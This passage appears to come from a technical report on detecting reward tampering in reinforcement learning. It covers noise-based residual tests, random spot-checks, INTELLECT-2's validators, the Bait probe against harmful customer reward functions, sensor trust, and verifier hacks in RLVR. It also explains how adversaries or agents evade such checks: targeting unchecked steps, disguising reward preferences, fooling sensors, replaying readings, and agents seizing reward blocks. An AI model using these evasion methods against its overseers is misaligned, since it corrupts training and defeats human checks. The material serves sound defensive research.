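Human ratings cannot be recomputed, because asking the rater again produces a new rating. The rater's opinion may have changed, and remembering the first rating may influence the second. But if the rater signs the original rating, the defender can check that the same number reached training.

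When an outcome is observed only once, such as the profit on a trade or a patient's recovery, the defender can recompute the reward from the recorded outcome but cannot repeat the event to check the record. The recomputed reward is therefore only as reliable as that record.

### A test for noisy rewards

Sometimes the log and the defender have separate readings of the same quantity, and each reading has its own error. For example, two cameras might each score how neatly the robot parked at the dock. Let the true score be $R$, and suppose the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. Without tampering,

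$$d = (R + e_1) - (R + e_2) = e_1 - e_2, \qquad \text{sd}(d) = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = 0.141.$$

Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true score but not the errors, and the residual is noisier than either reading. Because almost every honest step has a nonzero residual, a common compromise is to flag only residuals more than three standard deviations from zero, which here means beyond ±0.424. A normally distributed residual falls outside that range 0.27% of the time, so the defender can expect about 2.7 false alarms in 1,000 honest steps.

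If an adversary adds 0.2 to one reward, the residual is centered on 0.2 and crosses the threshold only if the errors add another 0.224, or 1.59 standard deviations. This happens about 5.6% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.283 would catch about 28% of such changes, but it would raise the false-alarm rate to 4.6%.

A better second camera helps only a little. Even if the defender knew $R$ exactly, the untampered logged reward would still have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The three-standard-deviation threshold would fall to 0.3, and the test would catch a change of 0.2 about 16% of the time.

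Averaging is much more powerful if the adversary keeps making the same change. The mean of 25 independent residuals has a standard deviation of $0.141/\sqrt{25} = 0.028$, so the threshold falls to 0.085. A persistent shift of 0.2 is about seven standard deviations from zero, so the test almost always catches it. Catching a persistent shift of size $s$ with 95% probability takes about $0.43/s^2$ residuals, which is 11 for a shift of 0.2 and nearly 1,100 for a shift of 0.02.

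Averaging the rewards does not help detect a change to just one of them. If one of the 25 rewards is too high by 0.2, the mean rises by only 0.008, and the chance of an alarm rises from 0.27% to 0.38%.

An adversary can also alternate between adding and subtracting 0.2, which keeps the mean of the residuals near zero but raises their variance from 0.02 to 0.06. The defender should therefore monitor both the mean and the variance. Neither test works if the defender's assumptions about the errors are wrong. For instance, a badly calibrated camera produces a persistent shift without any tampering.

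### Checking a random share of the steps

Recomputing every reward may cost too much, especially if each one requires a long test or a large model. Suppose the defender checks each step independently with probability $q$, and an adversary has altered $k$ rewards. Each altered reward escapes with probability $1 - q$, so all $k$ escape with probability $(1-q)^k$. If the other premises hold, the chance of catching at least one is therefore

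$$\Pr[\text{at least one catch}] = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

With $q = 5\%$, the results are:

| Altered rewards | Chance of at least one catch | Altered rewards the check flags, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |

The detection rate still averages only 5% in every row. Random checking is good at revealing repeated tampering, but after a catch, the defender should check everything else. It's a poor way to protect a single important number, such as a final benchmark score, which the defender should always check.

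Noise makes partial checking much weaker. If the rewards have the two-camera errors and the adversary adds 0.2 to 60 of them, each has only a $0.05 \times 0.056 = 0.28\%$ chance of being flagged. The chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to about 16%.

A defender can also use the same sample to estimate how widespread the tampering is. Cai and colleagues estimate how many correct answers a maths checker rejects by sending a random share of the rejected answers to a second checker and dividing the number of reversals by that share. Similarly, a defender who finds 3 false rewards in a 5% sample can estimate that the log contains about 60, although an estimate from three cases is rough.

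The calculation assumes that the adversary doesn't know which steps the defender will check. An adversary who knew could alter only the other steps, and the defender would have no chance of catching the tampering for any $k$. Choosing the steps pseudorandomly doesn't help if the adversary can work out the seed in advance.

One solution is to choose the checks only after the results are final. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does this for training updates. The trainer first records fingerprints of the model before and after an update. A hash of those fingerprints, the earlier records and a random number for the run then determines whether the system replays the update. The trainer learns whether the update will be replayed too late to swap the recorded result for an honest one.

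Liu and Sharma also have to stop the trainer from retrying until the checks miss every invalid update. If 1% of updates are checked and every check works perfectly, 300 invalid updates would all go undetected about 5% of the time. A trainer who could discard failed attempts would therefore need about 20 tries on average. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma allow one attempt for each random number and count an abandoned run as a failure.

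In their experiments, checking 1% of updates was nearly certain to catch data substitutions large enough to poison a model. Their proven bound also shrinks as a $k$-th power, but it can be much weaker than $0.99^k$. The fingerprint can miss some changes to the model, and the replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight, so an invalid update that the fingerprint missed could easily escape if it altered few weights. Rewards don't have this problem because the defender can compare the whole number.

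### What INTELLECT-2 checks

INTELLECT-2's training relied on volunteers' computers, which its developers didn't control. These computers, called inference workers, generated answers to maths and coding problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on those answers. Trusted validators checked the workers' files before the cluster used them.

The main check uses TOPLOC to verify that a worker used the current model. The worker records compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with those fingerprints. Processing a finished answer is much faster than generating one, so the check can take as little as a hundredth of the time. The comparison allows for small numerical differences between GPUs but still detects a different model or one with coarsely rounded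 weights.

An answer must also end either at the maximum length or with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 0.1, so that workers can't save effort by stopping early. A known formula determines each worker's problems, and the validator recomputes it to check that the worker didn't pick easy ones.

Rewards get much weaker protection. The workers themselves run the generated code against the unit tests, and the validators check only that the reported rewards and advantages are within set limits. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no step that recomputes the rewards. A worker that skipped the tests and reported a plausible mix of results could pass the reward check, because task rewards of 0 and 1 are both within the limits.

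Yet these rewards are among the easiest to recompute. The validators already confirm that the right model produced the answer and that it was given the assigned problem. With the reference answer or unit tests, they have almost everything they need. Comparing a maths answer or counting tokens takes little work. Rerunning the coding tests would take more, and the validators would need a sandbox for the untrusted code.

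INTELLECT-2 does recompute one other quantity, the probability that the model assigned to each token. Training uses these probabilities, but the workers' software didn't produce numerically stable values, so Jaghouar and colleagues recalculated them on the trusted cluster and trained on the new values.

Validators save more time by checking a random subset of the files. A worker who fails a check is fined and removed from the pool, so workers have a reason to be honest even about files that nobody checks. Suppose a validator catches cheating on a file with probability $q$, and the worker gains $g$ if undetected but pays a penalty $P$ if caught. Cheating loses money on average when $qP > (1-q)g$. At $q = 5\%$, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. This deters workers who want money, but perhaps not a saboteur. It deters false rewards only if validators check the rewards too.

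The decentralized platform grail uses a similar design. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), grail's validators compare fingerprints of the model's activations, with tolerances that adapt to differences between machines. They also "assign performance-based rewards", but it is unclear from the paper whether these are training rewards or payments to the workers.

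Both systems use exact checks where they can. When a worker downloads new model weights, its software compares their checksum with the trainer's and rejects the weights if the two differ. Copying a number should preserve every bit, but recalculating it on another machine may not. A defender can likewise record a noisy reward once at a trusted source and require every copy to match exactly.

### Probing a reward function that the defender can't run

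Some defenders never receive the reward function. Companies now offer reinforcement learning as a service, in which a customer supplies tasks and rewards while the provider trains the model. The reward function runs on the customer's side, so the provider sees only the rewards and cannot recompute them. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a customer can use such a service to undo a model's safety training for as little as $20 by rewarding harmful answers.

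Recomputing these rewards would only return the same numbers. The provider needs to know what the function rewards, and Bait tests this by sending it answers whose harmfulness the provider already knows.

The provider first trains a separate model to give harmful answers. During training, each prompt has a group of $G$ answers, and the provider secretly replaces $\varepsilon$ of them with answers from the harmful model. By default, 6 of the 24 answers are such probes. After the customer's function has scored the group, the provider calculates the reward divergence:

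$$\delta = \text{mean reward of the probes} - \text{mean reward of the other answers}.$$

If $\delta \ge 0$, the provider treats the reward function as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so training discourages what the customer tried to encourage. The provider never uses the probes in the training update.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how often this test misses a harmful function. They assume that all rewards are between 0 and $C$, and that a harmful function scores the probes higher by $\beta > 0$ on average. A miss requires $\delta < 0$. For this to happen, either the probes' mean must be at least $\beta/2$ below its expected value, or the other answers' mean must be at least $\beta/2$ above its own. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of $n$ independent, bounded values strays that far, to $\exp(-n\beta^2/2C^2)$. Adding the two probabilities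 gives

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\, G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right).$$

The bound is loose at the default setting of six probes. Since $\beta$ can't exceed $C$, the bound is always at least $2e^{-3}$, or about 10%. If $\beta$ is less than about $0.48C$, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Twelve probes would lower the minimum to 0.5%. The theorem doesn't limit false alarms.

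In experiments, the test did better than the bound, missing fewer than 10% of the harmful groups throughout training. On the default model and task, harmful training raised a harmfulness score from about 7 to 28.6, and Bait kept it at 6.8. Accuracy on the legitimate task was 95.7% with Bait and 91.9% without, a difference within the variation between runs. Results varied more on an online shopping task, where Bait lowered the harmfulness score from 61.1 to 22.0, give or take 14. On the default setup, training with Bait took 3.8% longer and used 46.7% more GPU memory, mainly because the harmful model also takes up memory.

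At first, the test falsely flagged around 75% of harmless groups, but false alarms became rarer as training went on. An untrained model fails most of its tasks, so its answers and the probes all tend to earn 0. Then $\delta = 0$, which counts as harmful under the rule. These mistakes do little damage, because reversing a group of zeros changes nothing. Still, a provider would need a stricter rule to use the test for accusing customers rather than adjusting training.

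Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the probes and tries to disguise the function's preference. This raised the miss rate to about 30%, but the model didn't become noticeably more harmful. The attacker couldn't reliably distinguish the probes from the model's own harmful answers, so the disguise also spoiled the rewards that the attack depended on. With only one probe per group, the disguise worked better and the harmfulness score rose to 13.7. Other disguises may work better, and Huang and colleagues leave most of them for future work.

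A provider could use the same idea to tell the delivery robot's harmless shaped rule from the damaging patrol rule, even if the log contains only straight runs. It could send the customer's function a move to score that the robot never made, from square 3 back to square 2. The shaped rule returns −12 for this move, and the patrol rule returns −1. The test move has to look like an ordinary one, or a dishonest customer could return −12 for it and keep using the patrol rule for training.

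## Trusted state and trusted sensors

Suppose the delivery robot is on square 4, and a fooled position sensor reports that it has reached the dock. The evaluator pays +10 for reaching the dock, so the log shows +10. The defender's record contains the same reading, so the authorized, intact reward code also returns +10:

### Why comparing rewards can't reveal a shared error

The false reading adds 11 to both rewards, so subtraction cancels the error. By part (ii) of the theorem in *STAR-GRPO*, a cleverer comparison wouldn't help, and the proof is short. Let $Z$ be all the differences between rewards that a test can use, and let $\phi(Z) = 1$ if the test raises a flag and 0 if it doesn't. Write $P_0$ for the distribution of $Z$ without an attack and $P_1$ for its distribution under attack. Tian and colleagues add the false-alarm rate to the miss rate:

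$$P_0[\phi = 1] + P_1[\phi = 0] = 1 - \big(P_1[\phi = 1] - P_0[\phi = 1]\big) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to the same event. If every reward has the same shift, even a random shift, then $P_0 = P_1$, so TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. In the robot's case, the false-alarm rate is 0 and the miss rate is 1. Ten separate copies of the reward code would do no better if they all used the same sensor.

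The inequality also covers errors that the two rewards only partly share. For example, the two parking cameras have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a bright lamp raises the first camera's score by 0.2 and the second's by 0.16, the difference between the scores shifts by only 0.04. The total variation distance is then about 0.11, so for a single parking score the false-alarm and miss rates of any test on the difference add up to at least 0.89.

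This limit applies only to tests based solely on differences between rewards. A record in which the robot jumps from square 2 to the dock in one step is suspicious even if the rewards match.

### Unaltered, authentic and true

People call a record "trusted" for at least three reasons, and recomputation needs the last of them:

- **Integrity:** nobody has altered the record since the sensor produced it.
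- **Origin:** the record came from the sensor it names.
- **Truth:** the record matches what happened.

Common security tools provide the first two:

| Tool | Integrity | Origin | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Yes, once the log has stored the reading | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, once the sensor has signed the reading | Yes, if the sensor's key is secret | No |
| Hardware attestation | Only for the sensor's software | Helps, by identifying the device and its software | No |

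An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The defender has to keep a recent hash where the adversary can't change it, or the adversary could alter an entry and rebuild the rest of the chain.

The sensor can digitally sign each reading with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the reading hasn't changed since. An adversary who can't forge signatures may still be able to delete a reading or resend an old one. For example, yesterday's genuine "dock" reading would pass the signature check today. If the sensor numbers each reading before signing it, the recipient can detect missing and repeated readings.

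Hardware attestation lets a device prove which software it started with. A security chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result, and the defender compares the hash with that of the authorized version. This can expose a sensor with altered software, though an adversary might still exploit a flaw in the authorized software after it starts.

None of these tools can show that a sensor reading is true, because they protect data only after the sensor produces it. If someone holds a photograph of the dock in front of the robot's camera, the camera can pass attestation and sign the image, and the log can store it unaltered, even though the image shows a photograph rather than the dock itself. The tools do force an adversary to manipulate the sensor or its surroundings, which may be much harder than editing a file.

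### How an agent can corrupt its own inputs

Everitt and colleagues analyse input tampering with causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent can use a quantity to gain reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that quantity, to a reward. In their model, the reward function doesn't receive the state of the world, $S_t$. It receives an observation,

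$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t),$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant features of the world appear in the observation. For the delivery robot, it describes how the position sensor turns a square into a reading. The path that makes tampering possible is

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2.$$

The agent's action changes how the sensor works, which changes the observation and then the reward. This path doesn't prove that the agent would benefit from tampering, because a diagram can only rule out an incentive.

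Some changes in $\Theta^O$ are normal. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, for instance, the view changes whenever the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count a change as input tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended. They also define input tampering by the features that matter to the task. If a photograph is placed in front of a camera, the image correctly shows the photograph but no longer shows where the robot is.

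A reward recomputed from $O_2$ relies on the same false observation as the original reward, whereas a separate sensor can supply information about the world that doesn't pass through $O_2$.

The paper's example is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world in which the agent's camera covers only four nearby tiles. The agent can add fake diamonds to the camera image by visiting certain tiles, and the fakes stay in view as it moves. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area, so the agent can earn the most by covering its view with fakes and then walking to the goal. A defender who recomputed the reward from the camera image would count the same fakes.

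An agent that navigates with the same camera that determines its reward has some reason to keep the image accurate, because it needs the information. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the reward function a separate camera removes this incentive. The defender can preserve it by computing rewards from the agent's camera and using the second camera only for the check. But if the agent loses reward when it is flagged, it may learn to fool both cameras.

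Everitt and colleagues propose two ways to remove the incentive. One is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, such a rule could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, which puts the diamond in the goal area and avoids the tampering tiles. They acknowledge that a rule this narrow is impractical, because it would be easier to program the behavior directly. A broader rule could withhold the reward after any visit to a tampering tile, but its designers would have to know about this way of tampering in advance. A defender could recompute the reward under either rule from an accurate record of the agent's actions.

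The other proposal, from Bill Hibbard, is to reward the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. An agent that saw the real diamonds before covering its lens may still represent where they are. The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. One version of the agent's model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a defender would have to store the model's version with each belief. This is a weak basis for recomputation because the record of what happened would come from the agent under suspicion.

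### Sensor failures in simulated robots

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a defence in seven simulated tasks, some of which imitate broken sensors. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot earns reward mainly for moving forward. When its forward speed exceeds 3.5 and the total contact force exceeds 400, the environment adds a bonus of ten times the force, so more than 4,000 in a single step. The bonus imitates a real problem in which hard footfalls overload a robot's accelerometers and inflate its speed readings. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner gets a bonus when it moves faster than 6 with its front tip below −0.23. The bonus is 1 for each millimetre below zero, or at least 230, and imitates a downward-facing optical sensor that overestimates speed when too close to the ground.

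Recomputing the reward would catch both bonuses in these experiments. Opryshko and colleagues describe an environment that adds the bonus to the reward but leaves the recorded readings unchanged. Applying the original reward function to those readings would give the reward without the bonus, so the residual would equal the bonus. On the physical robots that the tasks imitate, the speed reading itself would be false. Recomputing from that reading would return the inflated reward, so the check would miss the error.

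The table gives the likely result for all seven tasks, assuming that the defender has the agent's observations and actions and the reward rule without the artificial bonuses:

| Task | Source of the unwanted reward | Recomputing from the agent's own observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Bonus for hard contact at speed | Mismatch |
| HalfCheetah | Bonus for running with a low front tip | Mismatch |
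| Reacher | +50 for holding a robot arm in one small region for 15 steps | Mismatch |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 | Mismatch |
| Box Moving | Pressing a certain cell pays +5 | Mismatch |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No mismatch |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present | No mismatch |

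Tomato Watering is the only task with false observations, and recomputation fails there for the same reason it fails with the robot's position sensor. In Absent Supervisor, the observations are accurate, but the reward rule doesn't penalize the shortcut when the supervisor is absent.

The defence that Opryshko and colleagues tested first learns a model of the reward from data without hacking, so it doesn't need the reward function itself. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the defence trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do by the agent's current standards, and discards the experience if including it lowers the estimate. Over ten runs per task, ordinary agents exploited the unwanted rewards, while agents with the defence performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.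 In the three robot tasks, the defence made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

In Tomato Watering, the defence worked only when it estimated the copies' performance from trusted state, using a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is, but here somebody had to supply the true state of the tomatoes.

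One of their control experiments is close to recomputation. They froze the learned reward model after the clean period and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards. The resulting agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, the same five that have a mismatch in the table. The exceptions were Tomato Watering and Absent Supervisor, though the failure in Absent Supervisor seems to come from errors in the learned model. In one Ant run, the agent exploited such errors, and its predicted return rose far above what it could actually earn.

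A learned model also raises false alarms. In Box Moving, discarding every experience whose reward differed noticeably from the prediction lost useful data and kept the agent from reaching the best performance. A residual is strong evidence of tampering if the defender has the authorized rule, but it may be very weak evidence if they have only an estimate of that rule.

### Adding sensors

With two sensors, the defender can detect one false reading because the sensors disagree, but can't tell which sensor to believe. With three, a majority vote gives the correct reward if only one reading is false, for example when the robot's own sensor reports the dock and the other two report square 4.

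If at most $q$ sensors are false, the defender needs $q + 1$ sensors to detect a false reading and $2q + 1$ to correct it by majority vote. The majority vote in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has the same requirement, but the votes come from states that reveal the reward, not from sensors.

The benefit depends on how the sensors fail. Suppose each sensor gives the wrong answer to the question "Is the robot at the dock?" 1% of the time. The table compares independent failures with a case in which a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all the sensors at once:

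| Arrangement | Wrong answer accepted, independent failures | Wrong answer accepted, some shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, accepted only if they agree | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three sensors, majority vote | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Three sensors with a vote accept slightly more wrong answers than two that must agree, but the vote always gives an answer, whereas two independent sensors disagree about 2% of the time. The shared cause of failure matters much more than the number of sensors. It makes the two-sensor arrangement's error rate about eleven times higher, and adding sensors with the same weakness cannot bring the error below 0.1%.

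An adversary can also cause several sensors to fail together, because someone who has fooled one will probably try to fool the others. One false signal can fool two satellite-navigation receivers. A camera, a wheel counter and a pressure plate in the dock are harder to fool together because they rely on different physical effects. They should also have separate software, keys and network connections. If each sensor signed its readings, an adversary on the network could not replace all three readings with one false message.

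### Checking readings against the robot's motion

Even one sensor's readings may contradict what the robot can do. The delivery robot moves at most one square per step, so a record of it moving from square 2 to the dock in one step can't be true. The defender can reject that record without knowing anything about the rewards.

A careful adversary would have the sensor report squares 3, 4, 5 and the dock in turn while the robot stayed on square 2. The false log would then contain −1, −1, −1, +10, the same as the log of a real trip. To expose this, the defender needs a record of something else that a real trip would change, such as the current drawn by the motors or the charge left in the battery. Because wheels slip and batteries age, these checks usually need tolerances, which force a trade-off between false alarms and missed tampering that exact recomputation avoids.

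An adversary could also replay the readings from an earlier honest run. One defence from control engineering is to add a secret random signal, called a watermark, to the commands. For example, the defender might make the robot pause at unpredictable moments. Genuine position readings would show these pauses, but a recording wouldn't show them at the right times. The method fails if the adversary learns of the pauses in time to add them to the false readings.

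An adversary who understands how the robot moves can generate fresh readings instead of replaying old ones. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies this attack on a controller that has learned by trial and error and has no model of its environment. The adversary watches the system and estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state. It then takes control of the machine and sends the controller false states drawn from that estimate. Recomputing the rewards from those states would give residuals of zero.

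The controller can still test whether the states are consistent with its past experience. The expected value of an action obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

where $V^*(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state. For each state and action, the detector averages the difference between the two sides, using the controller's learned values, $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$:

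$$\bar d(s,a) = \text{average of } \big[\hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')\big].$$

If $\hat Q$ is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, this average eventually settles within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero when there is no attack. Under attack, the adversary's estimate $\hat p$ replaces the true probabilities $p$, which shifts the average by

$$\Phi(s,a) = \Big|\sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]\Big|.$$

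The average then settles at least $\Phi_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\epsilon$ from zero, where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift for any state and action. The two ranges don't overlap if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon.$$

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. It requires the adversary's errors about the environment to have a larger effect than the controller's. If it holds, the probability that the detector catches the attack and raises no false alarm approaches 1 as the number of observations grows.

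Suppose the delivery robot's wheels sometimes slip, so a forward command on square 5 reaches the dock 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of being on square 5 is about 9.78. An adversary who believes that the command works only 80% of the time causes a shift of

$$0.1 \times \big[10 - (-1 + 0.9 \times 9.78)\big] \approx 0.22.$$

Detection from this move alone is guaranteed only if the controller's values are accurate to within $0.22/3.8$, or about 0.06, which is demanding for a value near 10. In the original corridor, where every command works, the adversary could learn the effect of each move by watching it once. The shift would then be zero, so the detector would find nothing.

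An adversary that attacks during only a fraction $\nu$ of the steps is harder to detect, because the condition becomes $\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. If it attacks a tenth of the steps, the controller's values must be ten times as accurate to meet the condition. The condition can also be too cautious because it uses the smallest shift. A controller that often visits a state with a large shift may detect the attack even when the condition fails.

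Rani and Franceschetti prove that the controller's learning time must grow in proportion to the adversary's, and that no detector can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They tested the method on a random walk over 11 positions. In one demonstration, the method detected the attack when the controller had learned from five episodes of 1,000 steps and the adversary from one. They also ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of learning times, and a straight line separated the combinations where detection usually succeeded from those where it usually failed.

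The simulation used $\gamma = 0.4$, which makes detection much easier than in many real tasks. The required learning time grows with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$ and about 3,600 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A controller that plans far ahead may therefore need hundreds of times as much experience to keep the same advantage. The guarantee also holds only as the number of observations approaches infinity, so a single false "dock" reading may go undetected.

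### When every measurement looks good

Extra sensors and consistency checks detect tampering only if the adversary misses something. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied what a defender could do if the adversary missed nothing and every measurement indicated success. They built four text datasets, each with several measurements of an outcome and a hidden label for the true outcome. The measurements are always right in a trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome is bad. The task is to separate real successes from fake ones without using any hidden labels from the untrusted part.

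One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. The three measurements are the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and a text description of its contents. In the untrusted training data, all three measurements are good and the diamond is in the vault for 40% of the programs, while all three are good but the diamond is missing for another 10%. A defender who trusted three good measurements would be wrong one time in five. A second dataset uses stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, and a third uses programs that pass their tests but are wrong.

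Roger and colleagues trained small language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of the truth in the models' internal representations. One method learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, since a failed attempt at tampering often fools only some sensors. It did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. On the incorrect programs, none of the new methods clearly beat simple baselines. On the diamonds, four methods beat the baselines. In the paper's text, they fall well short of a detector trained on the true labels, but in its summary table they come close to it.

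In these datasets, the detector has more trusted information than it may seem to. It receives the whole program, including the lines that remove the diamond and fake the measurements, so its record of the actions is complete and true. Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to do it, and they describe some of the data as very artificial.

In their 2026 experiments, Opryshko and colleagues similarly followed a period of clean data with one in which the rewards may be false. They went further by letting agents discover the unwanted rewards during training, but they still needed an accurate model of the world for the one task with false observations. Neither project gives a defender a way to recover the truth when the records of both the actions and their results are false.

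### Simulators and physical robots

In a simulator, the defender can avoid sensors. The program stores the robot's exact square, so the defender can apply the reward function to that value even if the robot's simulated camera shows something else. In Tomato Watering, recomputing the reward from the simulator's memory would count only the tomatoes that were really wet.

The defender has to read the underlying state, not a measurement derived from it. In REALab, the platform where blocks store the reward, a score meter writes the agent's score to one set of blocks. A second program reads that score and writes the latest increase to another set, from which the agent gets its reward. Kumar and colleagues note that the agent can tamper with either set. Moving the reward blocks makes the number read differ from the number written, and the platform can measure that difference directly. Moving the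 score blocks means the reward is computed from a false score, so a defender who recomputed it from the stored score would get the same wrong number. Recomputing it from the simulation state would still give the correct one. In early experiments, an agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect.

A simulator's memory is trusted state only if the agent can't write to it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent using such a bug could change the score, the stored position or the rules for how the game world changes. Running the simulator on a separate machine wouldn't prevent this, because the agent carries out the attack through its normal game inputs. Replaying the same moves in a second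 copy of the game would trigger the same bug, so the defender would need a corrected version.

A physical robot's environment has no equivalent of the simulator's memory. Kumar and colleagues describe the true reward as efficiently computable "possibly only in simulation". Many robotics laboratories keep the robot away from the machines that calculate its reward, which protects the code and the log. But a sensor that observes the robot's work usually has to be near it, and may be within its reach. According to Kumar and colleagues, tampering, including accidental tampering, is also harder to avoid when the feedback depends on objects the agent has to handle for its task. A pressure plate under the dock is therefore better than a switch the robot has to press.

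The defender can sometimes make an expensive measurement that is much harder to fake. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI trading firm that alters the calculation of its own profits. Its accounts might show assets worth $1 million that would fetch only $10 if the firm sold them. Selling everything would expose the false accounts, but doing so regularly would cost too much. For the delivery robot, the defender could send someone to look at the dock. If that person visits after a random share of the reported deliveries, and the robot can't predict which, the visits will probably expose repeated false readings.

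## What a correct reward leaves undetected

If all five premises hold and every residual is zero, nobody has tampered with the rewards. The rule may still miss what the designers wanted. For example, a delivery robot that docks without its parcel may still earn a correct +10. Training can also go wrong when the rule is right, because the agent also learns from states and actions, which the check doesn't cover.

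### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many language models learn maths and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automated check, called a verifier, gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $R(x,y)$ be the reward, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The assumption that every correct answer passes is then $c(x,y) \le R(x,y)$. The paper calls a wrong answer that passes a hack, whether or not the model was trying to cheat.

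Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a hack. The expected reward is $p_G + p_H$, so nothing in the reward favours correct answers over hacks. Training can still favour one of them. In the paper's smallest example, the model has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable score for each. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, then

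$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G).$$

If the model starts out giving the hack more often than the correct answer, training shifts the odds further towards the hack, even though both answers receive a reward of 1.

In larger models, the answers share parameters, so the outcome also depends on how an update for one answer affects the others. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a verifier that initially accepted two-thirds of the answers. When hacks made up half of the accepted answers, correctness fell throughout training while the reward rose. When they made up 30%, correctness improved at first and then fell. When they made up 10%, correctness rose along with the reward.

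### One test and three possible intentions

Suppose a prompt asks for a function $f$ with $f(2) = 4$, and the verifier runs that single test. Answer A returns $x + x$ and answer B returns $x \times x$. Both pass, but whether both are correct depends on what the designers wanted:

| World | What the designers wanted | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any function with $f(2) = 4$ | Correct | Correct |
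| 2 | Doubling | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Squaring | Wrong | Correct |

Proposition 4.1 concerns a monitor that has to say whether any hacks exist. The monitor sees the complete training record, including the prompts, answers, verdicts, model parameters and gradients, but it has no other information about correctness. The proof compares a world without hacks, such as world 1, with one that has them, such as world 2:

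1. Training starts with the same model, verifier and random numbers in both worlds.
2. The model receives the same prompt and samples the same answer, say B.
3. The verifier calculates $2 \times 2 = 4$ and gives a reward of 1 in both worlds.
4. Training makes the same update, so the two models are still identical when the next step begins.

Repeating the argument for each step shows that the two records are identical however long training lasts. The monitor therefore gives the same verdict in both worlds, although it should stay silent in world 1 and raise an alarm in world 2. Averaging over the random numbers gives

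$$\Pr[\text{alarm in world 2}] = \Pr[\text{alarm in world 1}],$$

so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The theorem in *STAR-GRPO* has the same form, but there an attacker has raised the reward. Here the rewards are exactly what the verifier should return.

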